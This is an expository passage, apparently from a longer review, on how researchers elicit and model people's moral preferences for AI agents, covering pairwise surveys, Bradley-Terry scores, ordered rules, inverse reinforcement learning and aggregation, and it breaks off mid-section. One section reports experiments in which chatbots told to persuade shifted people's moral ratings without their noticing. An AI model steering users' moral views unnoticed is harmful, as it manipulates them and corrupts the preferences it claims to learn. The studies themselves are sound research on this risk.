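Whether people are asked to judge a case or recommend a policy can matter, because some moral priorities apply only to a policy as a whole. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows mathematically how questions about single cases can misrepresent such priorities.

To illustrate their reasoning with small numbers, suppose two shipments of insulin will reach the blockaded country, and each must go entirely to one of two towns. The larger town has 55% of the diabetics and the smaller town has 45%. A resident wants each town's share of the insulin to be as close as possible to its share of the diabetics. A policy's shortfall is the sum of the squared differences between each town's actual and ideal share.

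| Policy | Larger town's share | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Both shipments to the larger town | 100% | 0.405 |
| One shipment to each town | 50% | 0.005 |
| Both shipments to the smaller town | 0% | 0.605 |

The resident wants one shipment to go to each town. Suppose a researcher asks where the first shipment should go without mentioning the second. If the second will go to the smaller town, sending the first to the larger town reduces the shortfall by 0.6. If the second will go to the larger town, sending the first to the smaller town reduces it by 0.4. The resident doesn't know where the second will go and gives both possibilities equal weight, so the larger town seems the better answer. The same reasoning applies when the researcher asks about the second shipment. A researcher who treats the two cases as independent will conclude that the resident wants both shipments to go to the larger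 town. The larger town then gets everything, although the resident hoped for a division of 55 to 45.

If the towns are the same size, the two reasons cancel exactly and the wish for equal shares doesn't affect the answers. Suppose the resident gives equality 90% of the weight and the town where their family lives 10%. Every answer then favours the family's town. The researcher infers that both shipments should go there, which scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 by the resident's weights. One shipment to each town would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this, no number of questions about single shipments can reveal how much the resident cares about equality.

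The proof assumes that people treat every possible version of the rest of the policy alike, but real people may not. A resident might assume that the other town will get the next shipment, and answer accordingly. That is hardly better, because the answer then depends on an assumption the researcher doesn't know about.

Researchers can avoid the problem by telling people what will happen in the other cases, or by asking them to compare whole policies. Keswani and colleagues describe work by other researchers who asked people to compare policies for allocating resources. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities first, then using those priorities to interpret their answers about cases. They leave most of the details to future work. Questions about single cases may be enough for one robot in one fire, but a fleet of robots that fights hundreds of fires could neglect one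 neighbourhood entirely, even if every decision followed from what people had said about individual rescues.

### When a person cannot decide

A pairwise comparison usually requires people to pick an option. One of the kidney interviewees picked a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would have recorded only the choice. When Flanigan and Si reanalyzed the same 20 interviews, they found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of them, whereas Keswani and colleagues counted six people as uncertain. The counts differ partly because Flanigan and Si also included hedging, self-correction and going back and forth.

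Flanigan and Si distinguish two kinds of indecision by adding up a person's reasons for each option separately, which gives two totals, *s*⁺ and *s*⁻. A person is *indifferent* if *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is small, as when a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. A person is *conflicted* if the sum is large but the difference between the totals is small relative to it, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. With a threshold of 0.25 for both tests, totals of 0.5 and 0.4 mean conflict, because the sum is 0.9 and the difference is only about 11% of it. Totals of 0.05 and 0.04 have the same ratio but mean indifference, because their sum is only 0.09.

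The standard models treat both states as a close call, in which the person picks each option about half the time. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who instead fell back on some other habit when they could not decide. Each had hidden weights for five features, which an algorithm tried to learn from forced choices. When undecided, some tossed a coin, some went by their most important feature, and some chose the candidate most similar to themselves. The errors in the learned weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error, and their direction depended on the habit. People who fell back on their top feature seemed to care about it more than they did, and people who favoured candidates like themselves seemed to hold that bias as a moral view.

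These errors did little harm on average. In a typical decision, using the learned weights lost at most 2.6% of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates. But in the worst case, the loss was between 17% and 39% of the largest difference that could arise. Such cases are rare, but they matter for an agent that makes life-and-death choices, as do the typical ones.

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people answer "I cannot decide". The largest possible error in the learned weights was 2. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. When people had to choose and resolved their indecision exactly as the standard model predicts, the error after 100 questions was 0.16. When the algorithm discarded the undecided answers, it was 0.34. An undecided answer narrows down the possible weights considerably because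 it shows that the reasons on each side are nearly balanced, or that neither side has much weight.

Real surveys may gain less from an "undecided" option, because real people might use it to avoid thinking. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately. The algorithm was also given the features that mattered, and it picked its questions to be as informative as possible. With an extreme amount of indecision, the idealised forced choices did better. But Flanigan and Si point to earlier kidney experiments in which people often chose "undecided" when they could, so the option at least matches something people want to say.

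Letting people separate conflict from indifference barely changed how fast the algorithm learned, but the distinction could still matter for what an agent does. A resident who is indifferent between two rescues will presumably accept either, while one who is torn between them might want a human to decide.

### Choosing the next question

People get tired of answering questions, so researchers want to learn as much as possible from a few. One method is *active learning*, in which an algorithm uses a person's earlier answers to pick the next question that should be most informative. For example, if a resident sent the robot to the insulin when 50 diabetics were at risk but to the patient when only 10 were at risk, asking about 30 diabetics will reveal more than asking about 500.

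In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) object that active learning relies on assumptions that moral preferences may not satisfy. People's preferences must stay the same during the survey, the algorithm must use roughly the right kind of model, and the answers must not be too noisy. They simulated people who broke each assumption and compared two forms of active learning with picking questions at random.

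When the simulated people changed their preferences partway through, the better form of active learning recovered quickly if there were only five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both forms often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because the algorithm had chosen its questions to learn preferences that the person no longer held. Active learning also had little or no advantage when people decided by if-then rules and the algorithm assumed a weighted sum of features. This mismatch could realistically occur with real people, since many of the kidney interviewees used thresholds.

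Noise was less of a problem when it affected only the final choice, and the better method still beat random questions after about 20 comparisons. That advantage mostly disappeared if the weights themselves varied from question to question. The people were all simulated, so the results show when active learning would fail, but not how often it fails with real people.

These objections also apply to the gains from undecided answers, because Flanigan and Si used active learning in those simulations and gave the simulated people fixed weights. A cautious survey could mix adaptive questions with some random ones and a few repeats. The repeats would show whether a person's view had changed, and the random questions would test the fitted model on cases the algorithm had not picked.

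### Language models as interviewers

Interviews reveal people's reasons. Interviewing a whole country would be very expensive with human interviewers, but language models could do it cheaply. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested how much such an interview reveals about a person's choices. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions and three to five follow-ups that depended on the answers. Each person then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and a second model tried to predict those answers from the transcript.

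| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview made no reliable difference, and the statistics rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Tailoring the follow-up questions to each person did not help either. For the 26 people who also answered a fixed set of follow-ups, predictions were right 40.2% of the time with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones.

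Su and colleagues then had another language model search the transcripts for explanations of the wrong predictions. For 85% of those it checked, it found nothing in the interview that would have pointed to the person's actual choice. The transcripts did help the predicting model guess people's personality types. The researchers conclude that such interviews reveal a person's traits but not how they decide.

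The interviewer had asked about ten general psychological topics, not about dilemmas like those in the test. So the results are strong evidence against learning someone's ethical preferences from a general conversation about their life, but much weaker evidence against interviews like the ones about kidneys, in which people discussed the decisions the researchers wanted to understand. A language model interviewing residents for the firefighting robot would therefore need to ask them about fires.

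### Learning through argument

A conversation can also help people form new views. Szabo and Modgil illustrate this with Sally, who is planning a holiday with PAL, an imaginary assistant based on a language model. PAL suggests trips to Malaga and Lanzarote, and Sally asks for their carbon footprints. After seeing the figures, she prefers Malaga for environmental reasons. PAL reminds her that she used to prefer places with better-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that sustainability matters more this time, because the weather will be gorgeous in both places and she will hardly be in the hotel. PAL records this for future conversations.

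PAL could not have inferred from Sally's choice of Malaga alone whether she cared about emissions or just liked the city. It learns both her reason and when it applies from the conversation. On a rainy trip, the hotel might matter more to her. Szabo and Modgil describe this as a change in her credences, meaning that in this context she gives more weight to a consequentialist argument, which appeals to results, than to a deontological one.

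The label "deontological" doesn't fit the hotel example very well. Wanting good value for money is normally a self-interested preference, and nothing in the story suggests that Sally feels a duty to find a bargain. An assistant that made this mistake would count her convenience as part of her morality. The example is better at showing how to learn from people's reasons than at showing a conflict between two moral theories.

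Szabo and Modgil would like to use similar dialogues in surveys about moral dilemmas. Most people have never had to decide anything like the hospital case, so they may be unsure how to answer and want to hear arguments first. An answer given after hearing good arguments may well be better than a first reaction, but an assistant that supplies the arguments can also influence the preferences it is supposed to be learning. PAL chose which of Sally's past preferences to mention. If it had mentioned a different one, she might have reached a different conclusion, and PAL would have recorded that conclusion as hers.

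Some experiments show that the influence can be substantial. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. For half of the discussions, the researchers instructed the chatbot to change the person's rating. When it argued for a stricter view, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and were 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings did not change for the acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot, which avoided moral topics. People found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally convincing and likeable, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people had not noticed the attempt to persuade them.

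The persuading chatbot almost always moved ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their experiment shows what a chatbot can do when told to persuade, but it doesn't show how an assistant meant to be neutral affects people's ratings.

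An assistant may influence people's moral judgements even without good arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT advised people on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and its advice influenced their judgements whether or not it came with an argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people answered moral dilemmas after seeing responses that went against widely accepted norms. Responses from an AI model that explained its answers influenced people about as much as those from a human majority.

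Researchers who use dialogue to learn a society's ethical preferences should therefore record each person's answer before the assistant says anything about the case. They could also randomise which side's arguments come first. If residents who hear the case for the insulin first choose the insulin more often, the difference measures the assistant's influence. Asking people again after a couple of weeks can catch passing moods, but it would not reveal this influence, because the changes that Teng and colleagues produced were still there two weeks later.

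## Inferring a person's moral view from their answers

Even a long survey covers only a few of the fires a robot might face. To predict what a resident would say about a new fire, researchers fit a model to the answers they have. The model can be a set of weights, an ordered list of rules, a reward function or the name of a moral theory.

### Weights on features

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each option *i* a positive score *p*ᵢ. The probability that a person chooses option *i* over option *j* is

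P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

An option with twice the score of another therefore wins two times out of three. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, illustrate the model with three patients who need a kidney. Out of 100 people, 63 choose patient *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. If *a* has a score of 1, the best fit gives *b* a score of 0.57 and *c* a score of 0.40. These scores predict that 64, 71 and 59 people, respectively, would make those choices. The predictions cannot match the answers exactly because the model has only two adjustable scores to fit three percentages.

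Researchers often use the logarithms of the scores, *s*ᵢ = ln *p*ᵢ, because the formula then becomes a subtraction:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing *i*. It is 0 when a person chooses each option half the time, 0.85 when they choose *i* 70% of the time, and 2.94 when they choose it 95% of the time.

To predict answers about new options, researchers calculate each option's score from its features. Suppose a resident's score for saving the insulin is 0.1 times the number of diabetics at risk, and their score for saving the patient is 3. With 30 diabetics at risk, the resident is equally likely to choose either. With 40, the log-odds of choosing the insulin are 1, so the resident chooses it 73% of the time. With 50, they choose it 88% of the time. In practice, researchers start with the answers, and a computer searches for the weights, such as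 the 0.1 here, that make those answers most likely.

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney. They then had 289 other people each judge all 28 pairings of eight imaginary patients. These patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. The young, otherwise healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

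The two scores mean that people choose the first patient about 81% of the time, not that saving the first is four times as important as saving the second. If everyone slightly preferred the first patient and always said so, the ratio between their scores would be enormous. Freedman and colleagues give a similar warning, and they used the scores only to break ties between plans that allowed the same number of transplants. In their simulated kidney exchange, patients with the highest score got a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made almost no difference. An agent that adds up scores across people would depend much more on the exact scores.

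Freedman and colleagues fitted one set of scores to everyone's combined answers. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that the resulting algorithm always favours the young, healthy patient who rarely drank over one who drank heavily, although the scores imply that about 9% of answers would go the other way. Pooling can also hide disagreement. If half of a town ranks three options *A*, *B*, *C* and the other half ranks them *C*, *B*, *A*, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone answered at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by keeping each person's answers together and fitting a separate model to each person, or to clusters of similar people if each person gave too few answers.

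Separate models can still misdescribe how people think. A plain weighted sum counts a patient's second dependent as much as the first, which doesn't fit the thresholds that many people used in the kidney interviews. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that learns how each person converts a feature into a score, then adds up the scores. The paper applies this model to the answers of 55 people from the earlier kidney studies. For one participant, a patient's first dependent mattered far more than the second, and extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents.

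The new model correctly predicted 78% of that participant's choices on questions it had not seen, and a plain weighted sum predicted 76%. On average, both kinds of model predicted about 90% of choices correctly. A model can therefore predict well without describing how a person decides. The difference between the models would matter if the agent met a patient with six dependents, because a weighted sum would give that patient a large advantage that the participant never intended.

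Bradley-Terry also assumes that each option has a single score, so it cannot represent a preference that runs in a circle. Such preferences can come from a simple rule. Cousins and colleagues describe people who count how many features favour each patient and choose the one with the higher count. Suppose someone applies this rule to three invented patients and gives priority to higher numbers in every column:

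| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| *B* | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| *C* | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Patient *A* is better than *B* on years gained and dependents, *B* is better than *C* on years gained and waiting time, and *C* is better than *A* on waiting time and dependents. Someone who always picks the patient who is better on more features will choose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, and *C* over *A*. The Bradley-Terry model gives the three patients equal scores, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, even though the person's choices are perfectly predictable.

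### Ordered rules

In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed people five descriptions of how someone might decide: weighing the features, following a series of if-then rules, going with their gut, choosing the option they would regret least, or choosing the option that would bring them the most satisfaction or pride.

One simple kind of rule puts the features in a fixed order of priority. Someone who believes in "children first" looks at age, and considers other features only if age does not settle the choice. Researchers call this a *lexicographic* rule because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

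*Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas* (Mohsin, Kang and colleagues, 2022) tested such rules on 673 people. Each person imagined a plane about to crash with only one life jacket left, and ranked the passengers by who should get it. Participants saw seven features of each passenger, including age, health, income and the chance of surviving with and without the jacket. Each person's rankings amounted to 30 pairwise comparisons.

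To learn a person's rule, an algorithm checks how often each feature agrees with the person's choices. For age, it tries both "save the younger" and "save the older". It picks a feature at random, favouring those that agree more often, and puts it at the top of a list. It then sets aside the answers that this feature explains and repeats the process with the remaining features. The researchers ran the algorithm several times for each person and kept the list that fitted best.

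| Model | Accuracy on answers used for fitting | Accuracy on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered rule | 78% | 62% |
| Weighted features (logistic regression) | 79% | 64% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 64% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% |

The ordered rules predicted new answers about as well as the more complex models, and people can read and challenge a rule much more easily than a neural network. But none of the models did very well, since guessing would be right half the time. Mohsin and colleagues also searched all possible rules for the one that best fitted each person's answers, and these rules agreed with 80% of the answers on average. They take this as a sign that people may really decide this way, but the evidence is weak. Seven features allow 5,040 orders and 128 combinations of directions, or 645,120 rules, so some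 rule will usually fit 30 answers fairly well by luck.

The participants also rated how important each feature was to them. Rules built from these ratings agreed with 65% of their answers, slightly more than the learned rules achieved on new answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rating-based rules were tested on the same answers that Mohsin and colleagues had used to work out whether people preferred high or low values of each feature. The researchers conclude that dilemmas are probably a better guide than ratings, but these results give little reason to think that people are wrong about their own priorities.

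An ordered rule and a set of weights can also be impossible to tell apart from a person's choices. Suppose a resident gives priority to children, then to people with dependents, then to people in good health. If each feature is either present or absent, weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce the same choices as the ordered rule, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. So do weights of 100, 10 and 1. Being a child counts four times as much as good health under the first set of weights and 100 times as much under the second. No choice between two people could show which set is right, but an agent that added this resident's scores to other residents' scores might act differently depending on which set it used.

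### Rewards and the values behind them

Inverse reinforcement learning applies similar reasoning to sequences of actions. Researchers describe the situations a person can be in, the actions available in each, and where those actions lead. An algorithm then looks for a reward function under which the person's behaviour would earn the highest, or nearly the highest, total reward. A common version assumes that people choose each course of action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its total reward. With only two courses of action, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

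A single reward function does not show which values it serves, so Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the task into two steps. They first learn what each value means in a particular setting, using comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another, and represent each value with a separate reward function. They then infer from an agent's behavior how much weight it gives to each value.

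The method was tested on simulated firefighters in a burning high-rise building. They cared about two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, such as preparing equipment before fighting the fire, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk. The method recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave these values to within 0.002, and the learned models ranked more than 99% of random pairs of action sequences correctly. The conditions were very favourable, because the simulated firefighters chose by a weighted sum and the algorithm had access to their complete decision policies rather than a limited record of their actions.

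A second test simulated drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency on part of Shanghai's road network. One driver weighted these values at 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The method inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet predicted the driver's routes perfectly. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so it was impossible to tell from the driver's routes which of the two mattered. If a new road were fast but required a lot of fuel, a driver with the inferred weights might avoid it while the original driver took it.

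The weights also depend on the units, so saying that a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability means nothing without them. Suppose a driver gives efficiency, measured by travel time, a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. If the researchers measured travel time in a unit half as long, every time would double as a number, and the same driver would have a weight of 1 on each.

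Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. They acknowledge that this is not always true, since fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. In a morally divided society, some of the disagreement may be about what values mean. If everyone's model uses one meaning of fairness, a person who holds the other will seem to care little about fairness.

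### Naming a person's theory

Researchers can also try to classify a person under a named moral theory. In *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, Seakgwa (2024) built three prototypes that sorted people into utilitarians, deontologists, egoists and divine command theorists. Egoists hold that the right act is the one that is best for oneself, and divine command theorists hold that right acts are the ones God commands.

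The first prototype used questionnaires from moral psychology and classified people by comparing their scores with cut-offs. The second asked people to judge short stories about values such as care, loyalty and authority. It then used a formula from earlier research to predict how willing they would be to sacrifice one person for others. The third presented thought experiments and asked people which of four principles they would apply to each. It assigned them the theory whose principle they chose most often.

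Twenty people completed the study, of whom three used the first prototype, nine the second and eight the third. They then judged new scenarios and rated plain descriptions of the four theories. None of the three prototypes reliably assigned people the theory they went on to favour. One person whom the third prototype classified as an egoist gave the description of egoism the lowest possible rating and rated deontology highest.

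Of the 24 correlations between people's scores on the prototypes and their later answers, only two were statistically significant. One was a perfect correlation for divine command theory among the three users of the first prototype. But two of them had the same scores as each other on both measures, which left only two distinct points, and a straight line can always be drawn through two points. The other was 0.80, for utilitarianism in the second prototype.

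The study was too small to show that such tools cannot work, since even with its larger groups it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.9 or more. The cut-offs are a separate problem. In the second prototype, Seakgwa lowered the score a person needed to count as a utilitarian from 2.70 to 1.58, because testing with the higher cut-off had produced implausibly few utilitarians. None of the nine people who used this prototype scored above 2.16, so none would have counted as a utilitarian under the original cut-off. In a society, such a change could raise utilitarianism's credence from zero to more than half even if nobody's moral views had changed.

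Two participants were moral philosophers. Both prototypes they used labelled them utilitarians, the closest label available, but one described their view as "probably something like a rule utilitarian who is quite permissive" and the other as a mixture of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the ethics of care. Seakgwa suggests that most non-philosophers have no single preferred theory, and the developers of one of the questionnaires reached a similar conclusion from a much larger sample. If so, a tool that must give each person one label will make errors however good its questions are.

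### Answers that fit more than one theory

Even people who do hold a single theory may give answers that fit several. Suppose one resident is a utilitarian who wants the robot to save as many lives as possible. Another follows the rule "save as many people as you can, but never kill anyone". A survey asks both of them the first three questions below:

| Question | Utilitarian | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|
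| Save two people in one room or one in another? | Two | Two |
| Save five people or one? | Five | Five |
| Save one person or a valuable painting? | The person | The person |
| Shut a fire door, which saves five people but traps and kills a sixth? | Shut it | Leave it open |

Only the fourth question distinguishes them, and hundreds more questions like the first three would not help. A weighted model multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the two options on that feature. If neither option involves killing someone, that difference is always zero, so a weight of zero on killing fits the answers as well as a weight of minus one million. Two models that agree on every survey question can therefore disagree in a real case that involves killing.

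Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about cases where the theories they know of conflict. But they cannot ask about every feature that might matter, and people may hold principles that no researcher has thought of. Interviews can help, since the second resident could mention the rule against killing.

### Values and mistakes

People also make mistakes, and their choices alone do not show which ones were mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what they want, and a *planner* *p*, which represents how they turn wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and errors. Together, the two produce the person's behaviour, π:

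*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and has to infer both *p* and *R*. Suppose a resident always tells the robot to save the patient. They may value the patient's life more than the insulin and choose accordingly. Or they may value the insulin more but always choose the opposite of what they value, or value nothing and pick the patient by reflex. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching the resident for longer would not show which one is correct.

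Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second and third, absurd as they seem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so an explanation in which a person wants the opposite of everything and always errs is about as simple as one in which they behave sensibly. The explanation in which the person has no values may be even simpler than the true one, which has to describe all their biases. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

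They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's values or errors that the observer cannot get from behaviour alone. People constantly make such assumptions in everyday life and often agree on them. Researchers who run moral surveys assume that people mostly try to choose what they think is right and usually succeed. This assumption rules out the perverse resident, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn from a survey without it.

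Less extreme cases are harder. Suppose a resident saves one patient they can see rather than several diabetics they cannot. A utilitarian researcher might call this a bias towards visible victims, correct for it, and conclude that the resident would really prefer to save the insulin. A deontologist might see a duty to help people in immediate danger and leave the answer alone. Both accounts fit the resident's behaviour, but the robot would go to a different room under each. By deciding what counts as an error, the researchers would settle part of the moral disagreement before combining anyone's views. They would do better to ask the resident whether they stand by the choice, although this again assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

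Later work has examined what happens when researchers' assumptions about people's errors are roughly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so they work out mathematically how far people can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become wrong. They also cite experiments by Chan and others in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards and a more accurate model reduced them. Better models of human psychology can therefore help, but they cannot remove the need for normative assumptions.

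An algorithm can also misjudge a person's values if it is wrong about which options they thought they had. A resident may send the robot to the patient only because they did not realise it could reach the insulin. An algorithm that assumes the resident knew would infer that they care less about the diabetics than they do. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that such errors can be catastrophic for the inference.

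### Prohibitions written as numbers

Some people think certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. A weighted sum of values cannot express this, because a large enough gain in one value always makes up for a loss in another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no "ethical imperatives" and lets one value compensate for another.

Suppose an absolutist believes that a robot must never kill an innocent person, however many lives that would save. If a model gives killing a score of −1,000 and each life saved a score of 1, the robot will refuse to kill one person to save 1,000 but will do it to save 1,001. A larger penalty only raises this threshold, so the absolutist would reject any finite penalty. Researchers who infer the penalty from a survey whose most extreme question involved 1,000 lives learn only that it is at least 1,000.

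With a finite penalty, the robot can also weigh a risk of killing someone against the lives it would save. If shutting a fire door has a 0.1% chance of killing someone, the expected penalty is 1, and the robot will do it to save two people. Some absolutists would agree with that choice, because they object to intentional killing, not to every act that might cause a death. The score does not distinguish intentional killing from risking a death unless the researchers include the agent's intention as a feature.

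An infinite penalty has the opposite problem. Any act with the slightest chance of killing someone scores minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million risk of death scores the same as near certainty, and if every available act carries some risk, they all tie. Adding such scores to other people's would also let the absolutist's view override everyone else's.

An ordered rule comes closer, since it can put "do not kill" above everything else. But if the rule counts deaths by killing, it requires the robot to kill one person to stop someone else from killing two. A person who thinks "I must not kill" may reject that, because the prohibition concerns what the agent itself does. Instead of scoring prohibitions, researchers can remove forbidden acts from the list of options. They would then have to decide whose prohibitions to enforce and what the robot should do if every option is forbidden.

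### What the fitted numbers mean

A person's choices determine their utilities except for the zero point and unit of the scale. If a person gives the patient a score of 3 and the insulin a score of 1, adding 10 to both scores or multiplying both by 5 changes none of their choices. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and units, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales.

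Some comparisons within one person's scores do not depend on these choices. For the resident whose scores were 0.1 per diabetic and 3 for the patient, the patient counted as much as 30 diabetics. Doubling both scores does not change that ratio. Comparisons between people do depend on these choices, because each person's scores can have a different unit.

Bradley-Terry seems to provide a common unit, since the scores have to reproduce how often each person chooses each option. But the unit it provides is a measure of consistency. A gap of 1 between two options means that the person chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, whatever they feel is at stake. One extension of the model, described in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), makes this explicit by giving each person *u* a consistency parameter γᵤ:

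log-odds of choosing *i* = γᵤ × (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

In that extension, everyone shares the same moral scores, so researchers can estimate who is more consistent. If each person has their own scores, researchers can estimate only the product of that person's scores and consistency from the answers. Someone who sees a large moral difference but answers erratically can give the same answers as someone who sees a small difference and answers carefully.

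In an invented example, four residents answer the same question many times. One chooses *A* 95% of the time, and the other three each choose *B* 70% of the time.

| Residents | Usual choice | Log-odds for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | *A*, 95% of the time | 2.94 | 2.94 for *A* |
| Three | *B*, 70% of the time | 0.85 | 2.54 for *B* |

If the agent adds their raw scores, the one resident outweighs the three and the agent chooses *A*, although *B* would win a vote by three to one. The first resident doesn't necessarily care more than the others. That resident may have a simple rule, or just answer surveys carefully. Adding raw scores could even give the least influence to the people who thought hardest about the question, since people who took longer over the kidney cases were less consistent.

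The agent's action can also depend on a statistical convention, the shape of the curve that connects scores to probabilities. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, but the older Thurstone model uses the normal curve and often fits about as well. Suppose the first resident chooses *A* only 94% of the time. The logistic curve gives totals of 2.75 for *A* and 2.54 for *B*, so *A* wins. The normal curve gives 1.55 for *A* and 1.57 for *B*, so *B* wins.

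Some methods deliberately give consistent people more influence. This makes sense when everyone is estimating the same fact, such as which of two photographs shows an older person, because consistent people are probably more accurate. It makes less sense for moral views, because residents are the authorities on their own. Researchers could also ask people how strongly they prefer one option, but *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar ambiguity in such ratings. In a test on ratings of AI answers, stronger preferences predicted more agreement from other raters, but a stronger preference could mean either a larger difference in quality or a difference that was only larger relative to the noise. To add up scores across people, researchers need another way to set a common scale, such as giving everyone's scores the same range.

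A person who always makes the same choice has no finite score. Choosing *A* 99% of the time gives log-odds of 4.6, 99.9% gives 6.9, and 100% gives infinity. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry scores have a unique solution, apart from the choice of zero, only if the comparisons are *strongly connected*, meaning that the options cannot be split into two groups such that one group always beats the other. Answers from a resident with firm principles may well violate this condition, and so may answers from anyone asked only a few questions.

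Researchers usually deal with this by adding a penalty for large scores. For example, *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) adds 0.025 times the sum of the squared scores to the quantity it minimises. If a resident always chooses *A* over *B*, fitting that one pair with this penalty gives a gap of 2.65 between their scores. With a penalty one tenth as large, the gap is 4.48, even though the resident's answers are the same. If an agent added up raw scores, the penalty would therefore determine how many other residents this one could outweigh.

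## Summarising a society as a few weighted moral views

Once researchers have a model of each resident's moral view, the firefighting robot could score every act with every model and add up the results. Or the researchers could first summarise the residents' views as a few moral views, each weighted by its share of support, as with utilitarianism and deontology in the hospital example.

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, prefer to summarise a society as a few moral views. They think a separate model for every person would be too slow for an AI system that has to decide in a split second, while a single average model could neglect people with unusual preferences. Speed is a weak objection if each model is a weighted sum of features, because designers can combine even a million such models into one weighted sum in advance. A better reason to use a few views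 is that most people answer too few questions to support a reliable model of their own. Residents can also read and dispute a list of three or four views.

### Three classes of commuters

Martinho and colleagues used data from a 2017 experiment in which 99 people, roughly representative of regular car commuters in the Netherlands, judged proposals for a national transport scheme. Each proposal raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes per working day, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year and traffic deaths by 5 a year. Every participant supported or opposed each of the 16 possible combinations, which gave 1,584 answers.

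A *latent class model* assumes that a population contains several groups with different preferences, but that researchers do not know in advance who belongs to which. If P(*t*) is the share of people in class *t*, and P*ₜ*(*a*) is the probability that a member of that class chooses *a*, then a randomly selected person chooses *a* with probability

P(*a*) = Σ P(*t*) × P*ₜ*(*a*)

A computer searches for the class sizes and preferences that make the observed answers most likely. Martinho and colleagues settled on three classes. They use each class's share of the population as its credence, and its weights on the four features as its moral theory. The table shows how many points a proposal loses with each class if it makes things worse by the stated amount.

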